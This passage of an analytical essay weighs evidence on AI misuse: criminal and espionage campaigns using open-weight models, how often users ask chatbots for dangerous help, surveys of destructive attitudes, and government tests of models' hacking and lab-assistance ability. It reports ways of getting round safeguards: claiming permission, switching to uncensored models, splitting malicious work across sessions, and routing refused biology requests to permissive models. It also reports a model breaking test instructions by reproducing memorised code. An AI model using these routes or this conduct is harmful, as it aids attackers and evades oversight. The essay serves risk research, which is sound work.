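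The figures for ARTEX are ranges because the FBI gives only the months of its release and first known misuse. Somebody may have misused it within a day of release, and it took two months at most. This resembles the six days between Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, except that ARTEX's users harmed real organisations.

The figure for Cairn depends on a security check dated 23 April 2026. skills.sh's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026) records that the company Snyk examined instructions for installing a public framework of that name. If this is the same Cairn, it was available at least 100 days before the earliest operation that Unit 42 logged. Criminals may have used it earlier, but no known investigation has found such a case.

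The same caution applies to every row, so if the dates are right, each lag is an upper limit for that product. A provider of hosted models could calculate far better figures from its own logs. DeepSeek, for instance, processed knaithe's requests and could presumably find out when they began.

Attackers also don't seem to rush to the newest model. The Cairn attackers used GLM-5.2 in August and September, although Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Perhaps the older model was cheaper or already worked with their tools. Measuring the lag from the release of a particular version can therefore be misleading, because attackers only need a model that is good enough, and several such versions may come out before anyone uses one in an attack.

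### How much the investigations can prove

Investigators learned about knaithe, Snowball and exploit_agent from servers that the attackers had left exposed. These cases are unusually well documented because the servers held transcripts of what a person asked for and what the model did. But they only show what careless attackers did. Someone who ran a model on a private machine and secured the transcripts would leave evidence only in the victim's network, where it might be impossible to tell an agent's commands from those of a person running a script.

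The sample may also exaggerate the importance of Chinese models. Most of the cases involve Chinese-speaking operators, who might prefer DeepSeek regardless of its safeguards. Other cases involved closed models. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a criminal who broke into a company to extort money and told negotiators that he had used frontier AI models and agent frameworks built for attacks. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a framework that could start either Claude or a Chinese programming agent. Its operator had set up private connections to Claude and DeepSeek-compatible models alongside official ones.

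Cisco Talos, another security research team, found that safeguards made little difference in the cases it examined, whichever company had made the model. Attackers usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. In one case, an attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which finished the task. This is the clearest example so far of an uncensored version helping somebody to misuse AI. Such examples may be scarce because attackers have no reason to look for an uncensored version until an ordinary model refuses.

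Nearly all the investigators work for companies that sell protection against attacks. Unit 42's report on knaithe lists Palo Alto Networks products that can help, including the Frontier AI Defense service. At a briefing about that service, a Unit 42 executive claimed that AI gives socially motivated groups the tools and sophistication of a state-sponsored group, according to News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026). But in the knaithe report, Unit 42 described the campaign's impact as limited.

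The companies' commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the predictions than the logs, because a company could exaggerate what a case means much more easily than invent 70 transcripts. Several of the findings also go against that interest, such as Unit 42's statement that patching and careful control of accounts still work. The FBI has no commercial interest, but its alert draws partly on the same companies' research.

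The FBI alert's claim that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations needs better support, because the attackers in the best-documented cases don't fit that description. knaithe was an experienced researcher, Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and the Cairn attackers had gathered information on a target beforehand. Cisco Talos found that skill largely determines how much an attacker gets out of AI, and that unskilled users get no further than producing malicious programs that technically work. The South Korean suspects might be a counterexample, but the reports of their arrest do not describe their training.

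It is also hard to tell how much of the harm the attackers would have done without AI, because no investigator had a comparable group of attackers working without it. Vapor Panda was already spying on governments and energy companies, and AI seems to have helped it expand to pharmaceutical and semiconductor companies. knaithe's confirmed successes came from conventional methods. The strongest evidence that AI made a difference is the number of targets that a few people attacked at once in the Cairn and Vapor Panda campaigns.

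CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures suggest rapid growth, but part of the increase may reflect better detection, since researchers were learning to recognise ARTEX's traces during those weeks. Two months of data from one company are also a weak basis for prediction.

All these attackers wanted money, secrets or access, and none is known to have tried to kill anyone. In the three grades used here, the thefts are ordinary crime, and espionage is closest to that grade even when a state is behind it. The cases are strong evidence that people will use capable open-access AI for purposes they already had. But because thieves and spies generally need their victims to survive, the cases provide almost no evidence of how many people would ask it for help with mass murder.

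## How often people ask AI for dangerous help

The investigators of the ARTEX and Cairn attacks learned only about requests that had led to an attack. A company that hosts a model can also see requests that didn't, including those its model refused. These companies have published many cases from their records but very few figures on how often such requests occur. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing figures with collections of conversations and surveys of people who like the idea of destruction.

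### Why the records come from hosted models

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a two-stage search. Automated systems, including *classifiers* (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), first flag suspicious accounts and conversations. OpenAI then assesses each flagged case in context. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's investigators also follow leads from intelligence partners and public sources.

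No company has such records for models that people run at home, so the closest substitute is to examine computers that their owners have left open to the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days looking for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. At least 201, or about 0.1 percent, ran a model with a standard instruction that removed its safeguards.

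A news article on LexisNexis about the same research gives a higher figure. The researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. This test is much broader than looking for an instruction to drop safeguards.

Both figures describe how owners set up their models, not what anybody asked them. The sample is also unusual because every owner in it had changed Ollama's default of accepting requests only from the computer it runs on. A person planning a crime has good reason to keep that default.

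### What collections of conversations contain

Two research collections give actual shares, though their conversations are now several years old. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations held from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of different models. The researchers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation filter and counted a conversation as unsafe if the filter flagged any message from either the user or the model. Five percent of conversations were unsafe by this test. The researchers expected the true share to be higher because the filter might miss a lot.

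*WildChat* (2024) collects a million conversations from people who received free use of ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05 percent of users' messages, and another filter, Detoxify, flagged 8.12 percent. Together, they flagged 10.44 percent, but they agreed on little more than a third of those messages (3.73 percent of all messages).

The share also depends on where the conversations come from. *WildChat* reports that OpenAI's filter flagged 3.08 percent of a random sample from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* but 0.16 percent of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish. The ShareGPT figure is presumably lower because people don't publish conversations that embarrass them.

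These filters look for offensive or unsafe language, which is a poor guide to dangerous intent. They may flag a sexual story and miss a polite question about poisons. The users were also unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reanalysed 777,453 English conversations from *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models and tend to enter adversarial and explicit prompts early. The average conversation had fewer than two user messages. Because many of these users were testing models, the 5 percent is not a good estimate for people who use AI at work or for homework.

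### A thousand false alarms for one real request

Offensive language is common enough for a rough filter to measure, but requests for help with mass murder are much rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is malicious, and that a classifier flags every malicious request and one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a million requests, it will flag the malicious one and about a thousand harmless ones. A flagged request has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being malicious, even though the classifier labels 99.9 percent of requests correctly.

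In general, let p be the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If p is one in a million and s is 1, f would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be correct.

This matters for anyone estimating how common malicious requests are. In the example, a company that published the share of requests it flagged would report 0.100 percent, a thousand times the true rate of malicious requests. The published figure would rise only to 0.101 percent if malicious requests became ten times as common, and would stay at 0.100 percent if they stopped.

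A second check by a human reviewer reduces the number of false alarms. If the reviewer also wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, about one false alarm remains for each real case. But the mistakes are probably related, because a question from a toxicology student or a crime novelist could mislead both. At three minutes per conversation, the reviewer would also spend about 50 hours for each real case.

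Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of users who ask for help doing harm, but OpenAI has published a similar figure for suicidal thoughts. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts it at 1,500 users in every million. This figure doesn't measure misuse, since these people are in distress and are not, as a group, asking for help to hurt others. It does show that a company can estimate a rate from private conversations. Rarer behavior is harder to measure, and even at 1,500 in a million, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would account for most of the total.

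### What companies record about crime

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards had caught some and its investigators others. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent, or about 560 accounts, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Calculating the rate of such misuse would require Anthropic's total number of accounts and an estimate of how many offenders it missed.

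One person or team can also have several accounts, and many people can share one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives examples. An Iranian operator spread a malware project over free accounts in 16 separate organisations. More than a dozen unrelated customers reached Claude through a single account that served as a relay. A team in Russia building software for attack drones had nine accounts but used eight only for ordinary freelance work.

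Counting requests instead of accounts could undercount misuse. Claude refused nine of the Iranian operator's ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across later sessions. A filter that judged each message separately could count those ten requests and miss the rest of the project.

The report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and weapons. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", so we can't use them to describe the usual offender, but they show how much harm one user can attempt. For example, a Chinese company used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The company had told these users that everyone on the service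 was human.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes more ordinary fraud. Scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.

### Requests about weapons

There is at least a rough count of people who have asked AI about biological weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended their accounts. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, and ChatGPT still had only the 100 million users of its early months, two to nine users per million asked. ChatGPT has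 grown since, so the known cases are a smaller share of users, but OpenAI presumably missed some requests, which would make the true share higher. The count also combines requests about poisons and biological weapons, and includes novelists, testers and curious teenagers as well as would-be killers.

Anthropic's September report describes five biological cases in which the users were working scientists. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic judged Claude's help to be mainly clerical. The third case was a grant application about how relatives of the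 smallpox virus disable the immune system, and the last two were projects to redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes.

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All of this research is *dual-use*, meaning that the same results could help somebody make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic does not offer its service in the users' regions, so even a scientist with an innocent project would have had to hide their location, as these users did. The researcher in the fifth case also told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious but could still be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

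Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, a group it had already selected as worrying. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the total is not a count of misuse. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, drew a stronger conclusion. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she said the report gave real-world support to concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Anthropic concluded that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" were doing significant dual-use research with Claude, but said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases support Anthropic's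 wording better than hers because they show what the scientists were working on and how they got access, but not what anyone meant to do with the results.

Explicit requests may be the wrong thing to look for. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said users rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. Anthropic argues that people who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, since a careful person would present the work as normal science. Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

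This is plausible, but it makes the records very hard to interpret, because a harmless project and a well-disguised harmful one look the same. A count of explicit requests will miss the most capable people, and a count of worrying research will include many scientists who mean no harm.

Intent is clearer in Anthropic's six cases on conventional weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why it had failed. Building weapons is more serious than fraud, but a guided rocket would kill far fewer people than an engineered pandemic could.

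### Where refused requests went

The chikungunya request would normally have passed through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then routed biology requests to more permissive models and wrote a test to check that the kinds of requests Claude normally rejects didn't reach it. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

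After this change, Anthropic would have received fewer biology requests even if the scientists were asking as many questions as before. A company with strict safeguards may therefore see misuse decline on its own service when the requests have only moved elsewhere.

Anthropic does not say whether the permissive models were open-weight, but other users in its report ran models on their own machines. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the surveillance. A researcher in China had connected software for attacking air defences to a self-hosted model on an internal network. In cases like these, a provider can see someone building a system but not how anyone uses it afterwards.

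### Surveys of people who want destruction

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) tried to directly measure people's desire to start afresh by destroying the established order. They asked Americans to rate their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale. One was "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another described an occasional urge to destroy beautiful things. Their eight surveys had 10,921 participants between 2018 and 2022. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements.

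In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the questions to 12,250 people in four countries. A statistical method that groups respondents with similar patterns of answers produced four groups.

| Country | High Chaos | Medium Chaos | Rebuilders | Low Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10% | 16% | 8% | 66% |
| Australia | 8% | 21% | 11% | 60% |
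| United States | 5% | 17% | 10% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 15% | 13% | 70% |

People in the High Chaos group averaged about 6 out of 7 on every statement, including "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries." Rebuilders wanted to tear down institutions but mostly rejected destruction for its own sake. In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Kevin Arceneaux said that Rebuilders "don't want to hurt people".

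Estimates of the size of the destructive minority depend on the questions asked and the cutoff researchers use. An early version of Petersen and colleagues' *A "Need for Chaos" and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors* found that up to 40 percent of Americans had such motives to some degree. Brewminate's *Burn It Down MAGA Has a Driving Need for Chaos* reports that under 15 percent of the 1,600 Americans in a later survey were high scorers. In a Penn State survey, 7 percent of Trump voters and 3 percent of Harris voters strongly favoured letting political and social institutions burn.

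None of this measures how willing people are to act. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and many people who say that society should burn are expressing disgust with politics. Petersen and colleagues asked people whether they might share hostile rumours online, and some of the chaos-seekers wanted to do so to amuse their friends. Arceneaux and colleagues asked about illegal protest, which is far less serious than mass murder. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans in the High Chaos group rated themselves 2.8 points more likely to take part than those in the Low Chaos group. The difference among Britons was 0.9 points.

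Some of the High Chaos group may not have meant what they said. Agreement with any of the seven statements counts as a sign of chaos, so a bored person who agrees with everything will be placed in that group. Its American members also said they were more likely to join a lawful protest and to work for a political party, which could reflect either political energy or a habit of agreeing with everything. Petersen and colleagues checked for this problem by adding two statements with the opposite meaning, and the overall distribution hardly changed. This is reassuring about the average, but less so about a group as small as 3 or 5 percent. In the United States and Britain, many people in the Medium Chaos group admitted that they tend not to take surveys seriously.

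Comparing the surveys with the ChatGPT figures shows how large the gap between attitude and action could be. At five percent, the High Chaos group would be 50,000 people in every million, whereas known requests for biological weapons or poisons came from at most nine users in a million. Even if OpenAI had noticed only one such user in a hundred, the High Chaos group would outnumber them by more than fifty to one. The two populations differ, and somebody who enjoys the thought of destruction may never think of asking a chatbot. Even so, the surveys cannot be used to estimate the rate of attempts that the argument from numbers requires.

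### Estimates for the three grades

Demonstrations are common wherever people test models. A filter flagged 5% of a million conversations as unsafe, which is 50,000 within five months, on services much smaller than ChatGPT. A large share of these were probably sexual or rude rather than dangerous. Still, so many people probe models that the developer of any popular new one should expect forbidden requests on its first day.

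For ordinary crime, Anthropic's 832 bans for hacking average roughly two a day. At least that many accounts were involved, since the count leaves out fraud, other companies and everyone Anthropic failed to notice. Once criminals consider a public model useful, its provider can expect criminal requests continually, even if they are a tiny share of all requests.

The records on mass harm contain explicit questions from people whose intentions are unknown, and suspicious research by scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of wrongdoing. Between two and nine of the people who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons were serious if the rate was one in a hundred, and probably none were if it was one in ten thousand. The published evidence is compatible with both rates.

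## How far a dangerous request gets in controlled tests

A sceptic may accept that some people who ask an AI for dangerous help are serious but still expect little harm, because the model may be too weak, the user too unskilled, or the materials too hard to get. This objection concerns s, the probability in the argument from numbers that an attempt succeeds. Researchers can estimate parts of s by making dangerous requests themselves, using targets they own, and recording how far the model or its user gets.

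### Kimi K3 on a practice network

Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before it did so, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

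One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. The model is given a flaw and tries to build a working attack on it, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any program on the target, while the leading US models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

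The other test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The model starts with access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the route in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

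An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. But with only one success in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Trying again would also be harder outside the test. The practice network had no defenders or security software, the model wasn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the designers had built in a route. The owner of a real network might notice the first failure and block further attempts.

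Low scores do not prove that a model is harmless, though. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 on both tests, yet it was one of the models used in the Cairn campaign, which breached ten real organisations with some human help. Breaking into an office server with a weak password is much easier than attacking Chrome, which is among the most carefully defended programs in the world.

The comparison with US models does not directly show what members of the public can do, because the institutes switched off safeguards that are present in the public versions of those models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were left on during the tests and did not prevent it from attempting any of the offensive work. Kimi K3 may therefore have been more useful to an ordinary user with a malicious request, even though it was much less capable.

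It is unclear why Kimi K3, which was strong in other areas, did so poorly at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it partly on the answers of Anthropic's models, as a US government adviser has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If so, the weakness came from a gap in the training data that another developer could fill. But the allegation is unproven, and the low scores fit other explanations equally well, such as Moonshot having focused on other abilities.

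### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can use a new hacking ability outside the developer's control. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured this lag by counting the months between each open model's release and that of the closed model it matched. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience in security.

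GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has less confidence in this result because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

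Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that the model was around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But Barry estimates a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that the research group Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks.

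| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks | leading open models | 5.7 months |
| CAISI's parent institute | hacking tasks | GLM-5.3 | around 4 months |
| Barry | index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

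The two estimates for GLM-5.3 correspond to April 2026, four months before August, and to January or February, six or seven months before. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The estimates therefore differ on whether open models have caught up with the jump in ability that AISI observed that month. AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether they would.

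GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview, at least on ExploitBench. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 percent). Chance could explain a difference that small. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks on which both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a company trying to advertise its own products would be unlikely to report a near tie.

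By August, the best closed models had surpassed Mythos Preview, so a model that matched it would still be behind them. The UK and US institutes found that the leading US models completed attacks on about half of the ExploitBench flaws in July, far more than the 14 percent Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview. Some of this difference may come from how much time and help each laboratory gave the models, so scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

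When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If D is the doubling time and L is the lag, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open ones can. With both at 5.7 months, this is a factor of two. If D fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be nearly four. Open models would then be further behind in ability, but defenders would have no more time to prepare.

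### Whether the gap has narrowed

In November 2026, Wired reported that the gap between restricted models and those anyone can download had shrunk considerably, citing Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Vals built two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, achieved about 81 percent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model with public weights achieved 73 percent.

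The harder scenario required the model to break into one company and use its network to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives (87 percent), and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68 percent). If the overall figures combine the two scenarios, OpenAI's model must have scored below 81 percent in the easier one and DeepSeek's above 73 percent, so they were close there and DeepSeek's may have been ahead. The restricted model's advantage thus appeared mainly in the harder scenario.

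That is a reason to be careful about claiming that the gap has narrowed. Two models can score about the same on a task both can manage while one remains much better at harder tasks. A single round of tests also cannot show a change over time. AISI's figures are better evidence of narrowing, because the same institute measured the lag in two periods. But Barry's later estimate of six to seven months is no shorter than most of AISI's estimates. The gap probably narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026, but there is no good evidence that it has narrowed since.

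The Vals tests are more informative about price. An attempt with DeepSeek cost about $2 to $3, and one with OpenAI's model cost $17 to $46. AISI found a similar pattern, estimating that a full run on its practice network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A cheap model that often fails can still be the better bargain, since one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But extra runs only help if the model can succeed at all, and on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier.

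A test by the Israeli security company A Security was even more favourable to open models. The company planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had seven models search for them within its own four-agent system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The company built the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. However, its system gave each model the same 100 leads, so the models had to do much less of the planning that had stopped GLM-5.2 on AISI's network.

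### Longer attacks and real software

Planning over many steps has been improving too. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes more consistently than GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The Straits Times reports that by autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test.

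Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds "at least once" gives the same credit for one success in several attempts as for success every time. This suits a question about attackers, who can usually try again, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the tasks. In other tests, it repeatedly got the right answer by reproducing computer code from memory, which Irregular had told it not to do. High scores may therefore partly reflect memory, which would help less against a target that nobody has written about.

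Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the summer of 2026, the cybersecurity company Tenzai won a three-month hacking contest with the help of Z.ai's open-weight models, finding weaknesses in the live networks of businesses and government agencies. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, describes the contest as a proving ground for AI in the real world.

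These results partly address the complaint that simulated networks are too easy. They are weaker evidence about what an amateur could do, because Tenzai's staff are professionals. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Kumari also describes, a researcher spent only 20 minutes guiding a smaller version of GLM-5.3, which then worked for eight hours at a cost of about $20 and built an attack on a browser. Even such brief guidance may require expertise that an amateur lacks.

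### A network designed to resist attack

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test on a much better defended practice network, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with a security company and did not plant any route for the attacker. Its machines run automated security software, and its administrators' accounts have special protection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

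The models received an objective but no instructions on how to achieve it. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI noted that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier networks.

AISI also listed many limitations of the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models easier access than the designers intended. The network was small and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could escape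 a capable security team.

The result still weakens the argument that hacking requests fail because models lack skill. A model that can only attack careless organisations is limited by how many of them there are. If it can also defeat careful ones, at least when nobody is watching for attacks, the only remaining limit is the people who watch. AISI switched off the safeguards on all three models, so the public could not have repeated the test with the versions available to them. But a developer might eventually release the weights of a similarly capable model, which anybody could run without safeguards.

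OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models still lag by the four to seven months AISI measured, one would be able to do about the same between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and a few developers decide how fast open models improve and whether to publish them. AISI measured only hacking, and it cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, including biology.

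### Novices in a laboratory

A hacking model can carry out an attack itself, but people do most of the work in biology by hand, so testing the model alone is weak evidence of what its user could achieve. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a sequence of tasks in a physical laboratory, some with AI and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

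Too few people finished to conclude that AI is useless to a would-be bioterrorist, or even a hindrance. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to about four people with AI and five without, so two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI reducing success by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it.

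A trial of this size would probably have missed even a large effect. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a standard statistical test with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference less than a third of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the trial would have needed about 640 participants instead of 153.

So few participants completed the whole sequence that their results on individual tasks are more informative. Combining those tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a participant with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this comparison after seeing the results, which makes it less trustworthy than one chosen in advance. Because the interval includes both 1 and 2, the trial does not show that AI helped, but it also does not rule out that AI doubled a novice's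 chances at each task.

A modest benefit at each task could matter a good deal over a sequence of tasks. In an invented example, a novice has a 40 percent chance of completing each of three steps, and so a 6.4 percent chance of completing all three. Multiplying the chance at each step by 1.4, to 56 percent, raises the chance of completing all three to 17.6 percent, nearly three times as high. An improvement that large is barely consistent with the completion figures, so either the true benefit per task was smaller or the people with AI were unlucky.

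The trial does rule out a dramatic effect. Four novices in the AI group finished, whereas about 25 would have if AI had enabled a third of them to do so. Even allowing for chance, the completion rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13 percent, so the models of the time did not turn ordinary people into competent laboratory workers.

This is somewhat surprising, because models were already very good at answering questions about the same kind of work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched AISI's human experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later outperformed them by up to 60 percent. AISI also found that models did better than people with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and at answering questions about what had gone wrong with an experiment. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study could consult models of roughly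 this quality, but more than nine in ten still failed.

The most likely explanation is that expertise was not the main thing the novices lacked. A novice may not notice a mistake and so never ask about it, or may describe it so badly that the model diagnoses a different one. Even when the advice is correct, the novice still has to carry it out. If this is right, a model that gave better answers would help only slightly more, while one that could watch the work and point out errors might help much more. AISI reports that models are increasingly able to support people as they work in the laboratory, which is close to the patient guide that Amodei worries about.

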